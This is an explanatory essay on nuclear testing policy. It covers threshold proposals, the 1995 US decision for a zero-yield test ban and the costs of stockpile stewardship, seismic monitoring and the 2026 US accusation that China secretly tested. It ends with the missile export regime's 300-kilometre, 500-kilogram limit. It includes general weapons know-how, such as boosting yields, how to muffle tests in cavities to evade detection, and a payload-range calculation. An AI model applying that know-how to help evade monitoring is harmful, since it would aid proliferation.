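In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for American tests above one kiloton, as long as the Soviet Union observed the same limit and accepted monitoring on its territory. Congress dropped the measure before that autumn's summit in Reykjavik, in exchange for Reagan's agreement to submit the 1974 and 1976 treaties to the Senate. Reagan thus avoided the one-kiloton limit by agreeing to seek approval of the older 150-kiloton limit. The House passed a similar measure in May 1987, by 234 votes to 187, and a Senate version would also have allowed a small quota of tests of up to 15 kilotons.

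*A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) explains why a one-kiloton limit would have restricted warhead design far more than the 150-kiloton limit. A modern strategic warhead has two stages. The first, called the primary, splits atoms of plutonium or uranium, and its energy ignites the second. Designers boost the primary with a few grams of hydrogen gas, which adds a burst of neutrons once the core reaches about 100 million degrees. Reaching that temperature requires splitting about 1% of the core, which releases about 0.4 kilotons in a small practical primary. The paper estimates that a primary radiates energy efficiently enough to ignite the second stage at around ten kilotons. A one-kiloton limit would therefore have stopped designers from testing a new primary at full power, while the 150-kiloton limit allows explosions many times larger than such a test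 requires.

Smaller tests are harder to monitor. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that existing methods could reliably monitor a ban on tests above ten kilotons. Below that, it becomes practical to muffle a test by exploding it in an underground cavity, which can weaken the seismic signal as much as 70-fold. Most experts thought a limit of about five kilotons could be monitored with a good network of stations inside the Soviet Union and restrictions on where and how each country tested. Below one or two kilotons, nobody had shown that they could tell a muffled test from the many small earthquakes and mining blasts.

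The Office of Technology Assessment therefore outlined a limit that would fall in stages. The two countries would start at ten kilotons, build a network designed to monitor one or two, and lower the limit as experience with the network settled the technical disagreements. The office considered only what seismologists could monitor. It noted that governments might want a different limit for other reasons, such as to avoid setting it near yields where a slightly larger test would be especially valuable.

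Getting seismic stations onto Soviet soil had been an obstacle in 1963, but it no longer was by July 1986, when the Soviets let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up three manned stations around the Kazakh test site. A ten-kiloton limit, fifteen times stricter than the 150-kiloton limit in force, was therefore technically feasible.

The Reagan administration opposed any lower limit. It argued that a country relying on nuclear weapons has to keep testing them to be sure they are safe, reliable and effective. The laboratories also wanted to develop new kinds, such as warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding. Von Hippel and colleagues thought that a small quota of larger tests could address the concern about reliability. They conceded that the case for new weapons rested on a political judgement about what deters an enemy, which no choice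 of threshold could settle. When negotiators returned to the question in the 1990s, they chose a limit of zero over a small permitted yield.

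## What did it cost to get the United States to accept a total test ban?

In August 1995 President Clinton decided to seek a ban on every nuclear test explosion, however small. To win the support of the weapons laboratories and the military, he promised an expensive research programme to maintain the arsenal without tests, and said he would be prepared to leave the treaty if the programme failed. These promises did not persuade the Senate, which rejected the treaty in 1999. Thirty years after Clinton's decision, the United States is still paying for the programme and has not resumed testing.

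### A moratorium that few expected to last

The American moratorium on nuclear testing began as an amendment to a spending bill. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test in 1990, and France announced a moratorium in April 1992, but the United States tested again three weeks later. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test ban negotiations from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how Senator Mark Hatfield attached a moratorium to two bills in case one copy was lost. The copy in the defence bill disappeared. The other was in a bill that funded energy and water projects, some of them in Texas, and President George H. W. Bush faced an election that autumn. He signed the bill but made clear that he did not support a test ban.

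The law stopped American tests for nine months. After that, the government could carry out up to 15 tests before 30 September 1996. But any test for safety or reliability had to be part of a plan to install the resulting improvements in its warheads, so a test would commit the government to an expensive refit.

In the spring of 1993 most senior officials in the new Clinton administration wanted to use this allowance, and some wanted the eventual treaty to permit tests of up to one kiloton. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, whose department ran the weapons laboratories, asked for a delay to hear both sides. Most of the laboratory officials who briefed her wanted more tests, but she concluded that the arsenal did not need them. On 3 July Clinton extended the moratorium indefinitely. France and Russia then continued their own moratoriums, and Britain could not test because it used the American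 site in Nevada.

### Why the nuclear powers could not agree on a small yield

Negotiations on a treaty opened in Geneva in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, where each of the 38 member states had a veto. The five recognised nuclear powers bargained privately over how large a nuclear explosion a comprehensive ban would still allow.

The yields in the table come from UNIDIR. Most of the entries on what each size of test can show come from *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (Cochran and Paine, 1995). Cochran and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which wanted to ban all such tests.

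| Country | Largest test it wanted to allow | What a test of that size can show |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 pounds (1.8 kg) | Whether a warhead is safe in an accident, and how plutonium behaves when it melts or vaporises |
| Britain | About 100 pounds (45 kg) | The same things, with a clearer signal and more room for error |
| Russia | 10 tons | How to make a simple fission bomb lighter for the same yield |
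| France | 100 to 300 tons | Whether the hydrogen gas in a new boosted primary begins to fuse |
| China | Zero, or about 500 tons if the others insisted on a threshold | How the boost gas ignites and first burns |

France's upper figure is more than 150,000 times the American figure of four pounds, which came from a safety rule. If a warhead's chemical explosive goes off at a single point, for example because a bullet hits it, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds must be less than one in a million. American officials therefore saw four pounds as a margin for error.

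Other governments saw the four-pound limit as an advantage for the United States, with some reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons* (2001) cites a Natural Resources Defense Council count of 1,030 tests by the United States, 210 by France and 45 by China. A laboratory that has already compared its computer model with hundreds of large explosions can use a tiny one to check it further. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that China feared it lacked the technology for such small tests. It is also hard to keep an explosion that small. Cochran and Paine note that some American safety tests exceeded four pounds by tens or hundreds of tons. A less experienced country would want a higher limit to avoid breaking it by accident.

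Countries without nuclear weapons, any of which could block the treaty, would not have accepted a limit of 100 tons or more, because it would have let all five powers go on working on new warheads. In an August 1995 letter released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026), Clinton told the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, that other countries would regard a right to ten-ton tests for the five powers as discriminatory and refuse to sign. If the treaty gave everyone the same right, countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, could use it to improve their own bombs.

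The zero-yield standard, which bans any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, also favoured the country with the most test data. But it applied to every country in the same way, and no government had to accept a yield limit that suited a rival's laboratories.

A very low threshold might have been possible earlier. UNIDIR reports that in mid-1994 many delegations would have tolerated tests of a few pounds if that produced a treaty before the spring of 1995, when the NPT's members were due to decide whether to extend it. But the five powers had not agreed on a figure. France, which wanted to put off major decisions until after its May 1995 election, led the opposition to a draft text that might have sped up the talks, and the opportunity passed.

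### The decision for zero

On 11 May 1995 the members of the NPT made it permanent and set a 1996 deadline for a test ban. Four days later China exploded a bomb of roughly 100 kilotons. In June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests, and the American defence secretary confirmed that his government was considering a threshold of up to several hundred tons. Non-nuclear states that had just given up their main source of leverage felt cheated. By the end of June their delegations were warning that the Geneva talks would produce either a zero-yield treaty or no treaty.

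The Pentagon wanted the treaty to allow tests of up to 500 tons. Von Hippel and colleagues estimate that boosting begins at about 400 tons, so a 500-ton test would show whether it had started properly. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995), Robert Bell, Clinton's adviser on arms control, said all the agencies agreed that the United States would not need to test once its new research programme was complete, in about ten years, but that the Pentagon was worried about the years before that. If engineers found a fault in an indispensable warhead serious enough to require a new design, they would want to test the repair.

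O'Leary had asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, what small tests would add. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, gave the group's answer on 3 August, one yield at a time:

- Four pounds: to keep the yield this low, engineers have to alter the primary so drastically that the test reveals little about the real weapon. At best it could confirm that a warhead is safe in an accident, and the United States had no need to confirm that again.
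- 100 tons: the test would cover part of the fission stage before boosting, and the result could be misleading.
- 500 tons: the test would show the boost gas igniting, and designers could extrapolate from that to the full yield with some confidence. But each remanufactured warhead would need its own test, so testing would have to continue indefinitely. The treaty would become a threshold ban.
- More than about 10 kilotons: a repair to a really serious fault might need a test of this size.

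The last finding weakened the Pentagon's case the most. The 500-ton allowance was meant to guard against a grave defect, but a 500-ton test would have been too small to address some of the gravest ones. JASON thought a country with such a defect should leave the treaty and test at the yield it needed. It also suggested simpler precautions, such as putting more boost gas in a warhead or replacing the gas more often, which would give the primary a larger margin over the minimum yield it needs.

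O'Leary opposed the 500-ton threshold, so she may have hoped for this answer. But the fourteen authors included people who had designed nuclear weapons, and they acknowledged that 500-ton tests had some value. Their conclusions assumed that the United States would not develop new warheads, and a government that wanted new designs would have had much more use for small tests.

Clinton decided to accept a total ban on the night of 10 August, after what the Los Angeles Times (1995) called months of bickering inside his administration. Explanations for the decision differ. UNIDIR gives most of the credit to a public campaign that sent the government more than 35,000 letters and messages. French diplomats have credited France, which had indicated that day that it would accept a zero-yield ban. Bell told reporters that the administration saw very little chance of negotiating a treaty with a 500-ton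 limit. This last reason would probably have been enough, since a treaty right to test up to 500 tons was no use if insisting on it prevented any treaty. France confirmed its position on 16 August and Britain followed in September, according to the Acronym Institute. Yeltsin endorsed a zero-yield ban alongside Clinton in October.

France and China went on testing in the meantime. France carried out six of its eight planned explosions and finished in January 1996. China, which had never joined the moratorium, continued at about two a year until the summer of 1996. France wanted data for the computer simulations that would replace its tests. The United States had offered to share its own simulations, but this did not persuade Chirac to cancel the tests. Florick (1996), in *"Low Yield" Nuclear Experiments*, also links the French tests to new submarine- and air-launched missiles, and the Chinese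 tests to warheads for two new missile systems. Governments had also rushed to test before the 1958 halt and the 1976 limit, but this time the tests provoked so much anger that they helped bring about a stricter treaty.

### What Clinton offered in return

Clinton announced six conditions, which he called safeguards, for American membership of the treaty:

- a programme called science-based stockpile stewardship, to keep the existing warheads safe and reliable without tests
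- modern nuclear laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the basic ability to resume testing
- research to improve the monitoring of other countries
- intelligence on nuclear weapons programmes around the world
- a readiness to withdraw under the treaty's "supreme national interests" clause if the government could no longer certify a critical type of warhead

Stewardship was by far the most expensive of these. Part of it is surveillance, in which technicians take warheads apart, inspect and X-ray the components, and replace those that have aged badly. Scientists also carry out subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States conducted 13 in Nevada between 1997 and the end of 2000. The laboratories use the results in computer simulations of nuclear explosions, which they check against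 records of past tests. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore adds data on fusion by firing lasers at a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel.

An annual certification connects this work to the right to withdraw. Each year the secretaries of defence and energy, advised by the laboratory directors and the commander of the nuclear forces, must decide whether they still have high confidence in every type of warhead. Clinton said he would be prepared to leave the treaty and test if they lost confidence in a type that the country could not do without. This arrangement covered the same emergency as the Pentagon's 500-ton proposal, but no other country had to agree to it.

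It is less clear whether the laboratories really agreed. Bell said the national security agencies had recommended the decision unanimously, and Clinton said the laboratory directors had assured him that they could maintain the arsenal without tests. Florick, an Air Force officer who had advised the Pentagon on nuclear weapons, wrote that the laboratories had favoured small tests and that the Energy Department's headquarters had overruled them. Both accounts could be true, because a director could prefer to keep testing and still believe he could maintain the arsenal without it.

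The programme made it easier for the laboratories to accept an end to testing. UNIDIR says the government set it up in 1994 to draw them away from testing, and that by 1995 some of their scientists had a stake in its well-funded projects. Florick noted that both warhead-design laboratories had survived, although an official commission had recommended moving much of Livermore's weapons work elsewhere. He suspected that the programme's funding was partly political compensation to northern California for its recent loss of military bases.

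### What it has cost since

Florick put the cost of stewardship at $70 billion over 20 years, or $3.5 billion a year. The Department of Energy now reports much larger sums under the heading "Weapons Activities". It received $19.3 billion for 2025 and $20.4 billion for 2026, plus $3.9 billion from a separate law, most of which it will commit in 2026. It has requested $27.4 billion for 2027. These three years total about $71 billion.

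This comparison exaggerates the growth. Prices have roughly doubled since 1996, and Weapons Activities covers far more than the research tools that Florick had in mind. A growing part of it pays for making weapons. In 2026 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs the laboratories, testified to senators that the agency would no longer be "solely" a scientific stewardship organisation but would focus on weapons production. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* reports that a proposed cut to the clean-up of old weapons sites would pay for some of the work on new weapons. A promise made in 1995 can therefore explain little of this recent increase.

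The United States would have spent most of the original $70 billion even if the treaty had allowed low-yield tests. JASON concluded that the country needed a strong stewardship programme whether or not the treaty allowed tests below a kiloton. Florick, who wanted such tests, proposed a smaller programme alongside them and expected the total cost to be about the same. The money paid for maintaining the arsenal without full-scale tests, which every threshold the five powers discussed would also have ruled out.

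### Did the bargain work?

Opponents predicted that the arsenal would decay. *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* (Spring, 1995), a Heritage Foundation paper, called Clinton's decision a major step towards an America without nuclear weapons. Florick made a more careful argument. Most American warheads had a design life of 20 years, and their average age, then 13, would reach 20 in 2004. Nobody had seen these designs grow old, and he thought that no combination of experiments and computers could give as much certainty as a nuclear explosion.

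He was right about certainty, but the arsenal has not needed it so far. By his arithmetic the average warhead would now be more than 40 years old, although the government has since refurbished many of them. *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*, published in The Straits Times in March 2026, reports that the defence and energy departments still certify the arsenal every year. Outsiders cannot check these certifications, and the laboratories have an interest in showing that their programme works. But most laboratory officials wanted to test in the 1990s, and reporting a fault that only a test could resolve would have given them a strong case. The same article quotes a State Department official who calls not testing an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States. He was objecting to secret tests that he accused Russia and China of conducting, which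 both countries deny, rather than to faults in American warheads.

The new tools took longer than planned. Bell had expected all the facilities to be working within about ten years, but the National Ignition Facility did not achieve ignition, getting more fusion energy out of a capsule than its lasers put in, until December 2022. The government kept certifying its warheads in the meantime, so ignition was evidently less essential than the programme's supporters had suggested.

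Disarmament groups complained that stewardship would be too good a substitute for testing. The Western States Legal Foundation argued that experiments meant to replace design data from underground tests violated the spirit of a test ban. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican diplomat who chaired the talks in 1994, said advanced countries tended to give up a weapon or an activity once they could do without it, and then ban it for everyone else. Indonesia wanted the treaty to ban computer simulation too, but the nuclear powers would not have signed such a treaty.

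Stewardship preserved the skill to design weapons, which was one of its purposes, but a test ban limits what designers can do with that skill. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) concluded that under a ban a country can deploy with confidence only weapons within the range of designs it has already tested. That range is wide for the United States, which has conducted more than a thousand tests, and very narrow for a country new to nuclear weapons.

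This inequality caused trouble in Geneva. India blocked the treaty there in August 1996, and Australia had to take it to the United Nations, where 158 states voted in favour and only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*). Critics objected that laboratory testing would remain legal and that the treaty contained no commitment to disarm. India had already demanded more disarmament from the nuclear powers, and the permanent extension of the NPT had hardened its position. A smaller American research programme would probably not have persuaded India to sign.

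The bargain failed most clearly in the Senate. Clinton submitted the treaty in September 1997, and on 13 October 1999 the Senate voted 48 in favour and 51 against, when approval needed 67. Only four Republicans supported it. Republican support had already looked weak in 1995, when only two of the 24 senators who wrote to Clinton in support of a complete ban were Republicans. Florick had predicted that a Republican Senate might resist a treaty that ruled out tests of American warheads and that nobody could fully verify. When Clinton announced his decision, he conceded that existing systems could not detect very small tests with high confidence. Opponents could therefore quote him on this weakness, which had also troubled Eisenhower's negotiators forty years earlier.

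In 1963 Kennedy won the support of the Joint Chiefs by promising more underground tests, and 80 senators then voted for that year's partial ban. Clinton's safeguards offered the laboratories and the military a substitute for testing, but they gave sceptical senators no better way to detect a small foreign test. Still, the concessions look reasonable for what the treaty achieved in 1996. The United States gave up small tests that its own scientific advisers considered of limited use, and the other four recognised nuclear powers agreed to stop testing as well. Most of the money for the safeguards would have gone to the laboratories anyway. The more lasting drawback is that the safeguards require the United States to stay ready to test, so a later president could resume testing without rebuilding that ability from nothing.

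## Has the total ban on nuclear tests held?

No country that signed the 1996 treaty has openly tested a nuclear weapon since. But the treaty has never entered into force, and its monitors cannot identify very small explosions. Clinton admitted this weakness in 1995, and in 2026 the United States accused China of exploiting it.

### A treaty without legal force

There have been more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to Robert Floyd, head of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), cited in The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out the tests that followed the treaty, and none of them has signed it.

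By late 2026, 188 states had signed the test ban treaty and 179 had ratified it. It can take effect only when all 44 listed states with nuclear technology have ratified it, and nine have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Because any one of the 44 can block the treaty, India can still keep it from taking effect, thirty years after failing to stop the United Nations vote on it.

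Signing the test ban treaty creates some obligation by itself. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, cites Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which obliges a state not to undermine the object and purpose of a treaty it has signed. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) recounts that in 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers stated that any nuclear test explosion would do this, and that the Security Council recognised their statement in a resolution. Signatories therefore have a legal duty not to test, but other states cannot yet use the treaty's procedures for investigating a suspected test, which include formal requests for clarification and short-notice on-site inspections.

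Russia said it withdrew its ratification to put itself on an equal footing with the United States. It remains a signatory, and it promised not to test as long as the United States did not. It also kept building its part of the monitoring network. Floyd told Chernenko in the Kommersant interview *I am worried when states allow a return to nuclear testing* that Russia hosts 32 of the network's planned 337 facilities. The last of the 32 opened in December 2023, shortly after the withdrawal. Russia was evidently making a political point and was not preparing to leave the system.

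### What the monitoring network can detect

According to the CTBTO (2026), 307 of the 337 facilities were working by February 2026. Some record seismic waves, some detect sound in the oceans, and some detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Others sample the air for radioactive material, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

The seismic stations matter most for detecting underground tests. Each station's software compares the average strength of ground motion over a short period with the average over a longer one, and flags a signal when the ratio jumps. A computer in Vienna then searches for a single place and time that would explain the signals at several stations, and analysts check the result. A small explosion is hard to find this way because its waves may rise above the background noise at only one station or none.

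The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of one kiloton. It can now identify a test of about 500 tons, one-thirtieth the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, anywhere in the world. It can detect even smaller explosions where it has recordings of earlier events. Software can search new data for a waveform resembling an old one from the same spot, which lowers the detection threshold about tenfold (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*). At known test sites, this method might detect explosions of a few tons or less, according to a 2020 study cited by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

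But the signal from such a small event may not show whether it was nuclear or chemical, or even whether it was an explosion. Floyd expects the network's detection threshold to fall below 500 tons, but told Chernenko that the network would never detect yields near zero because it was not designed to.

### Muffling a test in a cavity

Setting off a nuclear test in an underground cavity can muffle it, which seismologists call decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, much of the energy melts and deforms the surrounding rock, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, most of the energy instead raises the pressure of the gas inside, and the rock springs back.

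The often-quoted muffling factor of 70 comes from a single American test. In 1966 the United States set off a 380-ton explosion in a Mississippi salt dome, inside a cavity left by an earlier bomb, and the seismic signal was about 72 times weaker than normal. Salt suits this because cavities in it can be large and tend not to collapse. In other rock, the factor would be around 20 to 40, according to National Academies figures that Liang cites. Kitov puts it at five to ten for chemical explosions in tunnel-shaped chambers.

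The actual yield is the apparent yield multiplied by this factor. For a signal that looks like ten tons:

| Where the explosion takes place | Muffling factor | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in rock | 1 | 10 tons |
| Tunnel-shaped chamber | 5 to 10 | 50 to 100 tons |
| Large cavity in rock | 20 to 40 | 200 to 400 tons |
| Large cavity in salt | about 70 | about 700 tons |

By the same arithmetic, a 35-kiloton test in salt would look like a 500-ton test, which is at the network's limit. In practice, nobody could muffle a test that large. Fully muffling even five kilotons in salt takes a spherical cavity about 73 metres across, roughly 900 metres underground. In 1976 the Soviet Union tried eight to ten kilotons in a cavity of that size. The cavity muffled the test by a factor of only 12 to 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it.

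Gas can also leak to the surface through cracks in hard rock, and muffling is less effective at high frequencies. For a one-kiloton test, the muffling factor falls from 70 at low frequencies to about 30 at 15 cycles per second, and instruments near the Chinese test site can often record waves of up to 20 cycles per second. This part of the National Academies report, written by seismologists, considers it not credible that a country of concern to the United States could hide a test of one to ten kilotons by muffling it 50- to 100-fold.

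According to Liang, the National Academies judged that a country could use tests between 100 tons and a kiloton to improve implosion designs and try out compact weapons. The United States says China has been working in this range.

### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had secretly conducted nuclear explosions and used decoupling to hide them. *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, the official text of his speech, gives one date, 22 June 2020, and says China had also prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. Floyd replied on the day of the speech that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020.

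Eleven days later, DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw released some evidence, a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan about 720 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes Yeaw as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion". Floyd then issued a fuller statement, saying that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. He said both were far below 500 tons and the data could not show what had caused them. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) finds it unclear why Floyd had not mentioned the events the first time.

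NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, estimated the size at 3 to 15 tons. It found the strong compressional waves typical of an explosion, but warned that a natural earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

SWP takes the accusation more seriously. It suggests that the first signal was a muffled explosion and the second was the cavity collapsing. It also argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons would be too large for the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments. But that estimate assumes that China muffled the explosion, which is part of what the United States has to prove, and without muffling the yield would have been about ten tons.

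The collapse theory also fits poorly with the CTBTO's coordinates, which put the two events about 60 kilometres apart. Osugi adds that both were more than 100 kilometres from the test site. Locations based on such weak signals are rough, so the coordinates neither support nor rule out a test.

Small events are also common in the region. When Kitov searched three days of data from western China for matches with earlier events, his software found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during working hours, which points to mining and other industry. Analysts had not confirmed these matches, and Kitov did not identify any of them as a nuclear test.

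China's ambassador Li Song called the charge groundless and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). He relied on Floyd's first statement, which was weak support because a muffled test of a few hundred tons would have been well below the network's detection limit.

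The public evidence does not show that China broke the ban. China does have a motive to test, since it has far less test data than the United States, and the United States may have secret intelligence that would settle the question. In the 1980s, by contrast, both sides agreed that a Soviet test had taken place and argued only about its size.

### The American order to test

On 30 October 2025, before any of this evidence came out, President Trump had ordered the Department of War (the Pentagon) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. Some people thought Trump wanted nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile tests. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon played down the announcement.

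Other governments took it seriously. According to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests*, Putin told his military to develop options for resuming tests, while his spokesman said Russia would keep its moratorium unless the United States broke its own. China reaffirmed its moratorium. In his February speech, DiNanno said "equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese tests that violated their moratoriums, which made the accusation against China part of the American case for testing.

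In March, The Straits Times reported DiNanno's testimony that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out underground explosions. By September the administration had taken no active steps towards a testing programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), although the association's director believed the White House was still exploring its options. SWP reports that the United States would need six to ten months to prepare a basic test and two to three years to prepare one with full instruments.

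The only related explosion the United States has announced used conventional explosives. The NNSA (2026) set them off underground in Nevada on 30 September to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the kind of testing that China denies conducting.

In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As of December 2026, none of their countries has openly resumed testing.

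### What counts as zero

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The five recognised nuclear powers are supposed to share the American reading that any self-sustaining chain reaction violates it. But Jeffrey Lewis, a scholar at Middlebury College, told NPR that Russia and China may think the treaty allows very small chain reactions. The United States accuses Russia of conducting experiments with such reactions. If Lewis is right, some of the alleged violations may reflect a disagreement about what the treaty prohibits.

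At a CTBTO meeting in late November, Iran's envoy questioned whether American subcritical experiments are compatible with the spirit of the treaty, according to Mehr News' *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites*. Under the common reading, the treaty permits these experiments. SWP estimates that each one releases fission energy equivalent to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT.

Seismic stations could not distinguish a subcritical experiment from one that slightly exceeded the limit and violated the ban. At yields near zero, other countries have to trust the tester or take measurements nearby. In 2023 the head of the NNSA proposed that the United States, Russia and China monitor each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. SWP reports that the Biden administration invited the other nuclear powers to send observers to Nevada, but Russia and China declined. On-site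 inspections would also help if the treaty ever entered into force, though inspectors would need to know roughly where to look.

The record for larger tests depends much less on trust, because a country that tested a primary at full power, around ten kilotons, would very likely be caught, even if it used a cavity. Under the 150-kiloton limit, the United States and the Soviet Union together carried out more tests in a typical year than the whole world has since 1996. Even if the accusation against China is true, the ban has coincided with an end to the full-scale tests that the nuclear powers once relied on to develop new warheads.

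The treaty only partly explains the halt in testing. Most of the nuclear powers had already stopped by 1996, and the United States had enough data to manage without more tests. Their restraint is also conditional. Russia has said it would answer an American test with its own. Its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in November that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, according to Panamericana's *Russia issues a warning on the restart of nuclear tests*. SWP thinks the United States would lose the most if testing resumed, because Russia and China have more to learn from it.

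## What became of the 300-kilometre, 500-kilogram limit on missile exports?

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which began in 1987, agreed to export almost no missiles or drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The limit helped to slow several missile programmes before it began to lose its effect. Both numbers remain in the guidelines, but the United States, which started the talks that led to the regime, now reviews drone sales as if the drones were fighter aircraft and has made some missile sales to close partners easier.

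### Where the two numbers came from

By the early 1980s several countries with nuclear ambitions were also trying to acquire large rockets. Iraq tried to buy rocket stages from Italy in 1979. India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974, launched a satellite in 1980. A rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a warhead, so American officials wanted to control rockets according to what they could do, whatever the buyer said they were for.

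*A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes Richard Speier's history of the negotiations on how a Pentagon working group chose the numbers in June 1983. A specialist at the Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear country was likely to develop would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The group settled on 500, near the bottom of that range. It based the distance on Korea, the most compact region where such missiles seemed likely to appear. A military planner there would need a range of about 300 kilometres to keep the launchers well back from the border and still hit targets well beyond it.

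The limit was therefore a proxy for a missile that could carry a crude atomic bomb across a small theatre of war. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests had suited the American weapons programme, but the missile limit was based on an estimate of the danger, and such an estimate can go out of date.

Seven Western governments announced the regime in April 1987. It now has 35 members, and NTI, an American group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, lists Russia, India and Turkey among them. China has never joined. The regime is voluntary and has no enforcement body. Each member applies the guidelines through its own export laws.

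MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* divide exports into two categories:

- Category I covers complete missiles, space rockets and drones that reach both numbers, along with major parts such as rocket stages. There is a "strong presumption to deny" these exports, whatever their purpose. A member may approve one on rare occasions if the buyer's government gives binding promises about how it will use the item.
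- Category II covers less sensitive parts and materials, many of which have civilian uses. It also covers complete missiles and drones that can fly 300 kilometres but cannot carry 500 kilograms that far. Members review these exports case by case.

An export that crosses the threshold therefore faces something close to a ban instead of an ordinary review. The rule is stricter for factories that make Category I systems, because members agreed not to approve the export of any such factory "until further notice". Members also follow a "no undercut" policy, so if one refuses a sale, the others refuse it too.

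Under the guidelines, the strong presumption against export also applies to a missile of any size if the exporting government believes the buyer intends it for weapons of mass destruction. This matters because the 500-kilogram figure came from the weight of an atomic bomb. In 1992 the members extended the regime to chemical and biological weapons, and a dangerous load of nerve agent or anthrax could weigh much less.

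### Trading payload for range

A missile that carries a heavy warhead a short distance can usually carry a lighter one further. The regime's technical annex therefore requires governments to consider this trade-off when they decide whether a missile exceeds the limit, rather than rely only on the seller's advertised range.

Suppose a company offers a missile that carries an 800-kilogram warhead 280 kilometres. The missile weighs 1,000 kilograms empty and holds 1,900 kilograms of propellant. Ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity while the engine burns, two formulas give its range:

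v = c ln(M₀ / M₁)

R = v² / g

Here v is the missile's speed when the propellant runs out, c is the speed of the exhaust (say 2,300 metres per second), M₀ is the mass at launch, M₁ is the mass after the propellant has burned, R is the range and g is 9.81 metres per second squared.

| Warhead | Mass at launch | Mass after burning | Final speed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 3,700 kg | 1,800 kg | 1,657 m/s | 280 km |
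| 500 kg | 3,400 kg | 1,500 kg | 1,882 m/s | 361 km |

With the lighter warhead the missile passes the limit easily. It belongs in Category I, even though the advertised range is under 300 kilometres.

Judging a missile by what it could do closes one loophole but also restricts weapons that few people fear. Israel's Arrow 3 is designed to shoot down other missiles, though someone could in principle convert its booster into an offensive weapon that exceeded the limit. Germany is now buying Arrow 3, but according to CSIS, a strict American reading of the regime blocked foreign sales for years, even though an interceptor is an expensive way to acquire an attack missile.

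### Staying under the line

A missile that carries 500 kilograms for 290 kilometres is almost as useful as one that carries the same load for 310, but much easier to sell. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to design export models just under the limit. This practice is lawful, and a government that only wanted to stop the larger missile might consider it a success. The practice becomes a problem if the buyer can easily extend the missile's range, for instance by changing software that shuts off the engine early.

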